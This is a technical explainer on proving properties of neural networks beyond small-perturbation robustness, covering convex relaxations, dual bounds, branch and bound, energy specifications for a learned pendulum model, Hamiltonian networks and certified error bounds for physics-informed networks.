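# Verifying neural network properties beyond robustness to small input changes

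## Specifications, verifiers and convex relaxation

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. A proof covers a continuous range of inputs, whereas testing evaluates the function on only a limited number of examples.

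These proofs usually concern the robustness of image classifiers. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier return a wrong label. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which changing each pixel by at most 0.0078 makes a classifier label a sloth a "race car" with over 99% confidence. Failing to find such a change is only weak evidence that none exists, because many networks that withstood weak searches had almost no resistance to stronger ones. Researchers therefore became interested in proving that no harmful change exists, and later in proving quite different properties.

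Much of the early work on those other properties came from the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In a March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues from the group set the field three tasks: testing efficiently whether a model has a list of desired properties, training models to have them, and formally proving that they do. They gave consistency with the laws of physics as an example of such a property, and acknowledged that correct behaviour is "often difficult to precisely state".

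### The general form of a specification

A specification is a relation between a network's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a stated set, the input set. Write $x$ for the input, $f$ for the network and $y = f(x)$ for its output. In the form that Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) use in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, a specification is a function $F$ together with an input set $S$, and the network meets it if

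$$F(x, y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in S,\ \text{with } y = f(x).$$

The function $F$ measures violation of the specification. For example, the requirement that an output never exceed 1.5 can be written as $F(x,y) = y - 1.5$. Any input in $S$ where $F$ is positive is a counterexample, and the value of $F$ there is the size of the violation.

Ordinary robustness is a simple case. A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, per label and predicts the label with the highest logit. Take a test image $x_0$ whose true label is $i$. The input set is a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of $x_0$. Usually this is every image that differs from $x_0$ by at most some $\delta$ in each pixel. For a rival label $j$, set $F(x,y) = y_j - y_i$. If $F$ is below zero over the whole ball, label $j$ always scores lower than label $i$. With ten labels, proving nine such specifications,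 one per rival, shows that the prediction cannot change within the ball. Each specification is linear in the logits, meaning that $F$ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

There are two ways to go beyond this, and they cause different difficulties.

Some specifications need a nonlinear relation $F$. Many requirements concern probabilities, which a classifier computes from its logits with the softmax function. Softmax divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so no linear function of the logits can express a limit on an average over those probabilities. Limits on the energy of a moving body are also nonlinear, because energy involves the square of the speed. $F$ may also have to compare the output with the input, as when a learned model of a pendulum must not predict more energy at the next moment than the pendulum has now. Qin and colleagues tested three such specifications,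 on energy, on the semantic distance between labels and on errors in sums of digits.

The other is a richer input set, with $F$ left linear. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) gives several examples. In one, an attacker may alter any $k$ pixels at most, which limits how many numbers change as well as by how much. In another, a network with one output must be monotonic, so that raising an input never lowers the output. The input set is then every $x$ at least as large as $x_0$ in all coordinates, and $F$ is $f(x_0) - y$. This set is far larger than a small ball. The sets in some control problems are larger still. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of tasks in which a safety property must hold at every state within the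 bounds of the system.

Ideally, a proof would cover all reasonable inputs, but Qin and colleagues point out that nobody can define that set for handwritten digits. They instead use small norm balls around test images, assuming that inputs close to real data are also reasonable. Such a proof does not cover inputs between the balls. The problem of defining reasonable inputs largely disappears when the inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, which is one reason some of the most complete results come from control and aviation.

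### Sound and incomplete verifiers

A specification holds exactly when the largest value of $F(x, f(x))$ over the input set $S$ is not positive. A search can therefore disprove it by finding a point in $S$ where $F$ is positive. The search starts at any point in $S$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases $F$ fastest, moving back to the nearest point of $S$ whenever a step leaves the set. If the search finds no positive value, the specification may still be false, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum.

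Dvijotham and colleagues show that finding the true maximum of $F$ is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, so nobody expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every network. Most of the methods below therefore give up exactness and compute an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is zero or less, the specification holds; otherwise, the result is "unknown".

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and incomplete if it may fail to prove a true one. The upper-bound method just described is sound and incomplete. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. In 2019 Qin and colleagues reported that complete methods could handle networks of up to a few thousand parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),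 while incomplete methods could handle several hundred thousand. Complete methods have since improved a lot, mostly by using incomplete ones as a component.

### One small network, bounded three ways

The main techniques all fit on a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. At most one of $x$ and $-x$ is positive, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, and its largest value is 1. A specification that $y$ must not exceed 1.5 is therefore true, but whether a verifier can prove it depends on how loose its upper bound on $y$ is.

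**Interval bounds.** Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, from bounds on the input. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. For a weighted sum, the upper bound combines the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. The lower bound does the reverse. In the example, $x$ and $-x$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, so each ReLU lies in $[0,1]$ and their sum in $[0,2]$. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property.

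Interval arithmetic allows $y = 2$ because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores the fact that both depend on the same $x$. For $y$ to reach 2, the first neuron would need $x = 1$ and the second $x = -1$. The method is fast, though, and the whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

**The triangle relaxation.** A convex relaxation replaces a hard, non-convex set of possible values by a larger convex set (one with no dents or holes) that is easy to optimise over. Plot the output $a$ of a ReLU against its input $z$, for $z$ between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$. The graph is a bent line. The smallest convex set containing it is a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

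$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The third is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, no relaxation is needed, because the ReLU is either the identity or zero over the whole interval. The triangle depends on $l$ and $u$, so bound propagation has to come first, and looser bounds make the triangle larger.

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$ the upper edge is $a \le (z+1)/2$. For the two neurons of the example this gives

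$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$. This bound is exact, and it proves the specification. It is tighter than the interval arithmetic bound only because $x$ stays in the formulas until the end. For larger networks, the triangles and the layer equations are combined into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a solver finds the maximum.

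**The dual method.** Dvijotham and colleagues reach the same bound from another direction. Give the inputs of the two ReLUs names of their own, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The network imposes the equations $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$. Now drop the equations, let $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ range freely over $[-1,1]$, and add to the objective a term for each equation, weighted by a multiplier:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \mu_1 (x - z_1) + \mu_2 (-x - z_2).$$

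When the three variables come from a real run of the network, both brackets are zero and the expression equals $y$. The maximum over all free choices of the variables includes these real runs, so it cannot be smaller than the true maximum of $y$. This property, called weak duality, holds for every choice of the multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are called dual variables.

What makes the method practical is that the expression falls apart into pieces with one variable each. With both multipliers at zero, each ReLU contributes its own maximum of 1 and the bound is 2, the same as from intervals. With both at $1/2$, the terms in $x$ cancel, and each neuron contributes the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z/2$ over $[-1,1]$. This function has a kink at zero and is otherwise straight, so it suffices to look at three points: it is $1/2$ at $z=-1$, zero at $z=0$ and $1/2$ at $z=1$. The bound is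 $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. (Dvijotham and colleagues write the brackets with the opposite sign, which in their notation makes the best multipliers $-1/2$.)

Intermediate multipliers also give valid bounds. If both multipliers equal some $m$ between 0 and 1, the bound is $2\max(m, 1-m)$. At $m = 0.3$ it is 1.4, which is enough to prove $y \le 1.5$. An algorithm that improves the multipliers step by step can therefore stop when the bound is good enough or time runs out, and its current bound will be valid. The search for good multipliers is an unconstrained convex problem, so every local optimum is global.

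Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best dual bound for ReLU networks equals the best triangle bound, so the dual method gains no precision there. Its advantages are that it also applies to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, for which each one-variable piece still has a formula for its maximum, and that it works for any bounded input set over which one can efficiently maximise a linear function. Such sets include those that limit the number of altered pixels, where one finds the maximum by ranking the possible gains from the pixels and adding up the $k$ largest. The method also yields a certificate, which is data from which a proof can be checked. Anyone with the network and the multipliers can recompute the bound without trusting the program that found them. Later work used a second neural network to generate the multipliers, since bad multipliers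 can only weaken the bound.

### Convex-relaxable specifications

The triangle relaxes only the network, not $F$. This is no problem if $F$ is linear, but if $F$ contains a square or an exponential, the verifier would have to maximise a nonlinear function over the relaxed set, which may be as hard as the original task. Qin and colleagues therefore relax $F$ too, treating it much like another layer.

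Suppose bound propagation has produced a box $S_{\text{out}}$ that contains all possible outputs. A specification is convex-relaxable if there is an efficient procedure that takes $F$, $S$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ and returns a bounded, closed, convex set $C$ containing every triple $(x, y, z)$ with $x \in S$, $y \in S_{\text{out}}$ and $z = F(x,y)$. To check such a specification on a network with $K$ layers, where layer $k$ has weights $W_k$, constants $b_k$ and activation function $g_k$, one solves

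$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \ & z \\
\text{subject to } \ & (x_0, x_K, z) \in C, \\
& x_{k+1} \in \mathrm{Relax}(g_k)(W_k x_k + b_k), \quad k = 0, \dots, K-1, \\
& l_k \le x_k \le u_k, \quad k = 0, \dots, K.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $x_K$ is the output, and $\mathrm{Relax}(g_k)$ is the triangle or its counterpart for another activation function. The limits $l_k$ and $u_k$ come from bound propagation. Every constraint describes a convex set and the objective is linear, so this is a convex programme. Its size grows in proportion to the network's.

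A negative optimum proves that the network satisfies the specification. Suppose some input violated it, with $F(x, f(x)) = z > 0$. The values the network computes at every layer for that input would satisfy all the constraints, because each relaxed set contains the true values. The programme would then have a feasible point with a positive objective, so its optimum would also be positive. A positive optimum does not prove a violation, because it may occur at a combination of values that no input produces.

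Nearly any $F$ whose range can be bounded quickly meets the definition, because a box is a convex set. Meeting it guarantees that a sound test exists, but whether the test ever succeeds depends on how closely $C$ fits.

The small network shows the effect when the specification requires that the square of its output never exceed the square of its input by more than 1.5, or $F(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 - 1.5 \le 0$. The specification holds because $y = |x|$, so the two squares are always equal. The relaxation of $t^2$ over $[l,u]$ has the curve itself as its lower edge and the line between its endpoints, $(l+u)t - lu$, as its upper edge. Interval bounds put $y$ in $[0,2]$, so the line is $2y$. The triangles still allow $y=1$ at $x=0$, so the programme returns $2 - 0 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and the proof fails. But the triangle relaxation has already shown that $y$ is at most 1. With that tighter range the line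 becomes $y$, the programme returns $1 - 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the specification is proved. The first attempt failed because the loose bound on $y$ loosened the enclosure of $F$. Even the second relaxation is far from exact, since it allows the squares to differ by 1 when they are always equal.

### Measuring what the relaxation loses

Nobody knows the true answer for a real network, so the loss cannot be measured directly. Qin and colleagues bound it with two numbers. The verification bound is the share of test inputs for which the verifier proves the specification. The adversarial bound is the share for which a search finds no violation. The true share lies between them, because every proved input satisfies the specification and no search can find a violation around an input that satisfies it. The verification bound is therefore below the true share by at most the difference between the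 two bounds.

If the search is poor, the gap overstates the verifier's weakness, because a missed violation raises the adversarial bound and widens the gap however tight the relaxation is. Qin and colleagues therefore restart their search from 20 random points. A narrow gap is good evidence that the relaxation is tight, but a wide one needs more investigation.

Some experiments with an exact solver show how much different causes can contribute to a failed verification. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers of handwritten digits and tested ordinary robustness with three tools: a gradient search, the triangle relaxation with the best possible limits for every neuron, and an exact solver with an hour per problem. The figures below, converted from the paper's error rates, are for a network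 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel.

| Training method | Verification bound (triangle) | True share (exact solver) | Adversarial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On inputs that a search had found to be harmful | 38.41% | between 65.63% and 83.75% | 84.14% |
| To reduce a proven bound on the worst violation | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

In the first row the gap is about 46 percentage points. The relaxation accounts for at least 27 of them, because the exact solver proved another 27% of the inputs safe. In the second row the gap is under 4 points, of which the relaxation accounts for 2.8 and the search for the rest. The looseness of the relaxation therefore depends heavily on the network, even when the architecture is the same, as it is in these two rows. Certified training, the method used in the second row, produces networks on which relaxations work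 well.

### The convex relaxation barrier and branch and bound

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of relaxation methods cannot close the gap in the first row of the table. The family covers the known verifiers that relax each layer's nonlinearity separately, whether they work directly with the constraints or with dual variables. They proved that all of these verifiers face the same limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, that limit is the triangle relaxation. They computed it by solving linear programmes for each neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time in total. The result was only modestly better than those of methods that need much less computation.

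*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a second small example of the barrier. The larger of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, is never more than 1. A network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The input of the ReLU lies in $[-1,1]$, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ for the ReLU and $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$ for the whole expression. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the bound on the whole expression is 1.5, and no further computation with the triangle relaxation can lower it.

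The barrier applies to relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of one number, its input $z$, and not to every relaxation of a single neuron, as people often describe it. The triangle is the best convex set for that one-input function. But $z$ is a weighted sum of several numbers, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the best convex set in terms of all of them. In the example, this adds the inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which holds everywhere on the square, and adding $x_2$ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, but a fast routine picks out the ones that matter. In the paper's tests, a quick propagation algorithm built on this routine proved more than exact optimisation over triangles could.

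Relaxing several neurons together gives tighter sets still, but it does not always eliminate the loss of precision. Mao and colleagues proved that for every relaxation that captures a fixed fraction of the layers exactly, short of all of them, there are networks on which the error is as large as one likes. Their proofs are formalised in the proof checker Lean. How often this happens in networks that people actually build is an empirical question.

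Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting a verification problem into smaller ones until each can be proved or refuted. A common way to split is to pick a neuron whose input may have either sign and treat the two signs as separate cases. In the example, when $x_1 \ge x_2$, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, the network returns $x_1$, and the bound is 1. In the other case, the ReLU is zero, the network returns $x_2$, and the bound is again 1. The split therefore solves a problem that the triangle relaxation could not. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed in a subproblem, the network is linear there and its relaxation is exact.

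Splitting neurons may not be enough to prove a nonlinear specification. In the earlier network, the difference $y^2 - x^2$ is always zero, but the relaxation allowed it to reach 1. Splitting at $x=0$ makes both neurons linear, but the relaxation still bounds the square above by a straight line, so on $[0,1]$ it allows a difference of $1/4$. Cutting that range in half reduces this to $1/16$. Each halving divides the error by four but never removes it, so a specification that holds with some margin will be proved after finitely many cuts, while one that holds with no margin may never be.

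Branching takes time because a network with $n$ unsettled neurons can require up to $2^n$ cases. Only good bounds keep that number down, by settling many cases at once. In practice, combining branching with relaxation works far better than relaxation alone. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 pair fast bound propagation with branch and bound. The winner proved 1,982 properties in the main track of the competition. A deliberately simple entry that used gradient search and bound propagation but no branching proved 544, though it entered 17 groups of tasks to the winner's 24.

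One of those groups of tasks came from an attempt to verify six image classifiers that certified training had already made easier to verify. The verifier that won the competition was given 60,000 ordinary robustness specifications, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including one in seven on the worst of the six networks. The unfinished tasks took nearly 35 days of computing.

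## Energy in a learned pendulum model

One of the three nonlinear specifications that Qin and colleagues tested concerns a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum, a weight on a rod that friction gradually brings to rest. The state of the pendulum consists of its horizontal position $w$, its height $h$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. For a rod of length $l$ and a weight of mass $m$, with $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity, the energy is

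$$E(w,h,\omega) = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2} m l^2 \omega^2,$$

where the first term is potential energy and the second is kinetic energy. The network takes the current state and returns a prediction $(w',h',\omega')$ for a tenth of a second later. Friction only removes energy, so the prediction should satisfy

$$E(w',h',\omega') \le E(w,h,\omega).$$

The inequality describes dissipation, although Qin and colleagues call it conservation of energy, because it lets the predicted energy fall by any amount. A network that always predicted a motionless pendulum at its lowest point would satisfy it at every real state and be useless as a model. A test of conservation would also need a lower limit on the predicted energy. The one-sided version is still useful, because a model that adds a little energy at each step can make long simulations wildly wrong. Lyapunov conditions, which engineers use to prove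 that a controlled system settles down, have the same form. The power-flow equations of electricity grids are quadratic too.

### Relaxing squares and products

A general quadratic specification contains squares of variables and products of pairs of variables. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the outputs in one vector $\alpha = (1, x, y)$, and let $X$ be the matrix of all their products, so that $X_{ij} = \alpha_i \alpha_j$. Any quadratic function is then a weighted sum of the entries of $X$:

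$$F(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij} X_{ij}.$$

The vector includes a 1 so that linear terms are also products of its entries. $F$ is now linear in $X$, and the only difficulty is that the constraint $X = \alpha\alpha^T$ is not convex. The relaxation replaces this constraint with some of the inequalities it implies.

Bound propagation supplies limits $l_i \le \alpha_i \le u_i$. Neither $\alpha_i - l_i$ nor $u_i - \alpha_i$ can be negative, so the product of two such differences cannot be negative either. Multiplying out the four possible products for a pair of variables gives the McCormick inequalities, which date from 1976:

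$$\begin{aligned}
X_{ij} &\ge l_i\alpha_j + l_j\alpha_i - l_i l_j, & \quad X_{ij} &\ge u_i\alpha_j + u_j\alpha_i - u_i u_j,\\
X_{ij} &\le l_i\alpha_j + u_j\alpha_i - l_i u_j, & \quad X_{ij} &\le u_i\alpha_j + l_j\alpha_i - u_i l_j.
\end{aligned}$$

For a square, where $i=j$, both upper limits reduce to the chord $(l+u)\alpha - lu$, the same line as in the earlier example with $y^2 - x^2$. The lower limits are tangents to the curve, and Qin and colleagues replace them with the tighter limit $X_{ii} \ge \alpha_i^2$, which is the curve itself.

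The chord lies above the curve by $(u-\alpha)(\alpha-l)$. This error is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $(u-l)^2/4$, so it grows with the square of the interval's width. The largest error is 0.01 on $[0.4, 0.6]$ and 0.25 on $[0,1]$, which is five times as wide. A quadratic relaxation that works well on small input sets can therefore become useless on larger ones.

The pendulum's own numbers give an idea of the size of this error. The rod is half a metre long, and the network works with the cosine and sine of the angle and a tenth of the angular velocity, which keeps its inputs between $-1$ and 1. Write $c$ for the cosine of the angle from the upright position, $v$ for the scaled velocity, and $c'$ and $v'$ for the predictions. In joules per kilogram, the specification becomes

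$$\frac{F}{m} \approx 4.9\,(c' - c) + 12.5\,(v'^2 - v^2) \le 0.$$

The solver maximises $F$ by setting $v'^2$ to its chord and $v^2$ to its curve, where the relaxation is exact, so only the predicted velocity $v'$ causes an error. If the limits on $v'$ are $\delta$ on either side of some value, the chord overstates the energy by at most $12.5\,\delta^2$, which is 0.005 joules per kilogram for $\delta = 0.02$ and 0.045 for $\delta = 0.06$. Bound propagation may give wider limits for $v'$ than those on the input, which makes the error larger.

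The McCormick inequalities constrain each product separately, which can lose a lot of information. Take the specification $-(a-b)^2 \le 0$, which is always true, with $a$ and $b$ in $[-1,1]$. Its relaxed form is $2X_{ab} - X_{aa} - X_{bb}$. At $a=b=0$ the inequalities allow $X_{ab}=1$ and $X_{aa}=X_{bb}=0$, so the bound is 2 and the proof fails. Qin and colleagues therefore also require the matrix $X - \alpha\alpha^T$ to be positive semidefinite, which means that $t^T(X - \alpha\alpha^T)\,t \ge 0$ for every vector $t$. The true products satisfy this, since they make the matrix zero. Choosing $t$ with a 1 for $a$, a $-1$ for $b$ and zeros elsewhere gives $X_{aa} - 2X_{ab} + X_{bb} \ge (a-b)^2$, which proves the specification.

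This constraint takes a lot of computation because its size grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. Qin and colleagues verified one of their pendulum models with and without it. With it, they proved the specification for 0.9 percentage points more of the test states at radii up to 0.02, and for 4.8 points more at larger radii up to 0.06. They attributed the small gain to the small input sets.

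The energy contains squares but no products of two different variables, so in theory the two relaxations give the same bound for this specification. In any solution allowed by the relaxation without the semidefinite constraint, each off-diagonal entry of $X$ can be replaced by the true product $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ without changing $F$ or violating the McCormick inequalities. $X - \alpha\alpha^T$ then becomes a diagonal matrix without negative entries, which is positive semidefinite, so the new solution satisfies the semidefinite constraint too. The measured gain presumably comes instead from how the solvers handled the two relaxations, for example from replacing the curve $\alpha_i^2$ by a few tangents in the version without the constraint. The semidefinite constraint could matter much more for a specification that contains products of different variables.

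### How much the verifier proved

Qin and colleagues generated 90,000 pairs of successive states with MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and set 27,000 of them aside for testing. Their network had two layers and 120 parameters. Each input set was a norm ball around a test state. A radius of 0.01 corresponds to about 5 millimetres in each direction and 0.1 radians per second in angular velocity.

With so few variables, the network could also be evaluated on a very fine grid of 239,000 points. At radius 0.02, the grid contained no violation for 73.98% of the test states, and the verifier proved the specification for 70.00%. At radius 0.06, the difference between the two rates was 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times faster than evaluating the grid, and its advantage would increase with more variables because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

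The grid check proves nothing about the states between the grid points, although the paper describes it as exhaustive. Covering those states would require a limit on how quickly $F$ can change between points, and the paper gives none. The 73.98% is therefore only an adversarial bound, and the relaxation may account for only part of the gap of about four percentage points.

The balls also contain states that no pendulum can have. The cosine and sine of an angle always satisfy $c^2 + s^2 = 1$, so the real positions lie on a circle, but a norm ball lets $c$ and $s$ vary independently. At 45 degrees and radius 0.06, one corner of the ball has $c = s = 0.767$, which would need a rod 8% longer than the real one. A violation there is harmless but still makes the proof fail. If the grid contained only real positions, some of the gap would come from these corners and not from the relaxation. Adding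 the constraint $c^2+s^2=1$, which becomes the linear constraint $X_{cc}+X_{ss}=1$ in the matrix formulation, would remove most of them with little extra computation. The published relaxation does not include it.

The specification also leaves almost no margin for error for some states. A pendulum that hangs nearly still loses almost no energy in a tenth of a second, so even a small prediction error can violate the inequality. This may explain some of the violations that the grid check found for 26% of test states, although the paper does not report where those states were.

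### Does a higher verification bound mean a better model?

Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum models. The training loss for model A had three terms: the prediction error, the difference between predicted and true energy, and a penalty for any rise in energy. The training loss for model B included only the prediction error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with energy terms | yes | no |
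| Prediction error on test data | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Verification bound at radius 0.06 | 64.16% | 34.53% |
| Rollout of 200 steps | close to the true path, comes to rest | keeps oscillating |

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next step, and 200 steps cover 20 seconds. Model B had a 25% lower prediction error but a much worse rollout. Qin and colleagues took this as evidence that verification can identify the better of two models when ordinary testing cannot.

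The 64.16% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, which are supposed to come from the same model A. Adding the 22.05-point gap at radius 0.06 gives 86.21% of test states without a violation on the grid, compared with 73.98% at radius 0.02. This share should fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different model or set of states.

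Even if the table is right, it does not show that verifiability predicts quality. The energy terms in model A's loss penalise exactly what the specification measures, and they could have improved both the verification bound and the rollout without any further connection between the two. The motionless model described earlier would have a very high verification bound but a very poor rollout. A better test would be to train many models with the same loss from different random starts and check whether those with higher verification bounds also had better rollouts. For comparison, the test should also include a measure that takes less compute and needs no verifier, such as the share of test states at which the predicted energy rises.

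Later work supports the more modest claim that a low prediction error does not guarantee sensible energies. In *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), diffusion models, which build up a sample by gradually removing noise, generated paths whose energies varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as those of the true paths. *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026) compares two networks that predict how light scatters from structures that absorb none of it. Their prediction errors were comparable, but the ordinary network's predictions created and destroyed substantial amounts of energy. The network with energy conservation built in had an energy error of only about $10^{-6}$.

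### Building the law into the architecture

If the architecture guarantees the law for every possible setting of the weights, nobody has to verify it afterwards. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this with the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics. Their network takes a position $q$ and a momentum $p$ and returns a single number $H(q,p)$, which plays the role of the energy. The motion follows from its derivatives:

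$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0,$$

so $H$ stays constant along every path, apart from small errors in the numerical integration. The guarantee covers all states and costs nothing to check. In simulations of a spring, a frictionless pendulum and two orbiting bodies, the true energy also stayed much steadier than with an ordinary network.

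The approach has two weaknesses. The first, which Greydanus and colleagues point out, is that it does not account for friction. They trained a network on measurements of a real pendulum that slowly lost energy, but the network roughly conserved energy. The design assumes that a conserved quantity exists, so it is wrong for the damped pendulum in the verification experiment.

The other weakness is that $H$ is only what the network learned. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that $H$ may differ substantially from the true energy even when the predictions fit the data well, because training matches only the derivatives of $H$, and small errors in a derivative can add up to a large error in the function. In the paper's experiments with chains of pendulums and springs, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no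 better than ordinary networks with the same rollout error. The paper attributes most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks to predicting accelerations and obtaining changes of position from the velocity. Ordinary networks that did the same came close to the same accuracy. Energy errors and rollout errors also rose together across many models, which offers some indirect support for the reasoning about models A and B, but the study measured errors in the energy itself, not the share of states with a proof.

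Newer designs include friction. Baheri and Lindemann (2025), in *Metriplectic Conditional Flow Matching for Dissipative Dynamics*, split the motion into a part that conserves energy and a part that removes it, and tested the result on a damped pendulum with steps of a tenth of a second. The energy rose far less often during a five-second rollout than with an unconstrained network, but it still rose occasionally. When the true energy formula is known, they can also correct the predicted direction of motion by subtracting any component that would increase the energy. This correction avoids the objection about learned energies because it uses the true formula, but a step of finite length can still raise the energy slightly because the energy surface curves.

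*GENERIC-FNO* (Sulskis and Ravi, 2026) extends the idea from a few variables to whole fields, such as the temperature along a bar. Its networks conserve a learned energy and never reduce a learned entropy, with errors of about $10^{-13}$, not counting those from time-stepping. They remained stable over 200 steps, while every unconstrained network in the comparison diverged or collapsed. However, each training step took about ten times as long and a prediction more than four times as long, and the networks were less accurate on problems where the field moves without spreading. In a long simulation of heat flow, the learned energy remained constant as designed, but the physical energy fell too slowly. A verifier that used the physical formula could have detected this error, which the built-in guarantee does not rule out.

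### Proven error bounds

Proving a limit on a network's distance from the true dynamics is more informative than proving something about energy alone, because it also limits how far the network can break any other law that the true system obeys. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove such limits over entire regions, in up to seven dimensions. They divide the region into boxes and replace the true dynamics in each box with a linear function plus a bounded remainder. An existing verifier can then check the resulting linear specification. If the proof fails because the remainder is too large, they split the box. The remainder shrinks with the square of the box's width, like the error of the chord.

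If every scaled output were within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the predicted energy could rise by at most about $30\,\varepsilon$ joules per kilogram for scaled velocities up to 1, because the true pendulum never gains energy. The method needs the true dynamics, or at least linear bounds on them, so it is mainly useful for networks that replace a known but slow or complicated model.

Often the true solution is unknown but the equation it must satisfy is known. A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a partial differential equation, which relates a quantity's rates of change in time and space. The network takes a time and a position and returns the value of the solution there. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the two sides of the equation fail to match. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual of a network $u$ is

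$$r = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) bounds this residual over every time and position in the problem. Its method, partial-derivative CROWN, extends CROWN, a form of bound propagation that encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. The chain rule turns the network's derivatives into another layered calculation, which includes the slopes of the activation functions. The method encloses these slopes between straight lines as well, and uses McCormick inequalities to bound products such as $u\,\partial u/\partial x$. It then repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the proven bound is furthest from the largest value found by sampling.

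| Equation | Largest squared residual, $10^4$ samples | Largest squared residual, $10^6$ samples | Proven upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row shows the danger of checking only a finite set of points. The network, which another group had published, looked excellent on ten thousand samples, but a million samples included a point where it failed completely. The proven bound is only about 1% above the value at that point, so no other point can be much worse.

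The drawback is that the proofs are slow. Eiras and colleagues ran them on a laptop, and the Burgers network, which had trained in 13 minutes, took three days to verify. Nearly all of the precision comes from splitting the input domain into pieces. After 10,000 seconds, the bound for Burgers' equation was 13.0, compared with 2,780 for interval arithmetic. Reducing it to 0.103 took two million splits. These problems have only two input variables, and the number of pieces needed rises quickly with more.

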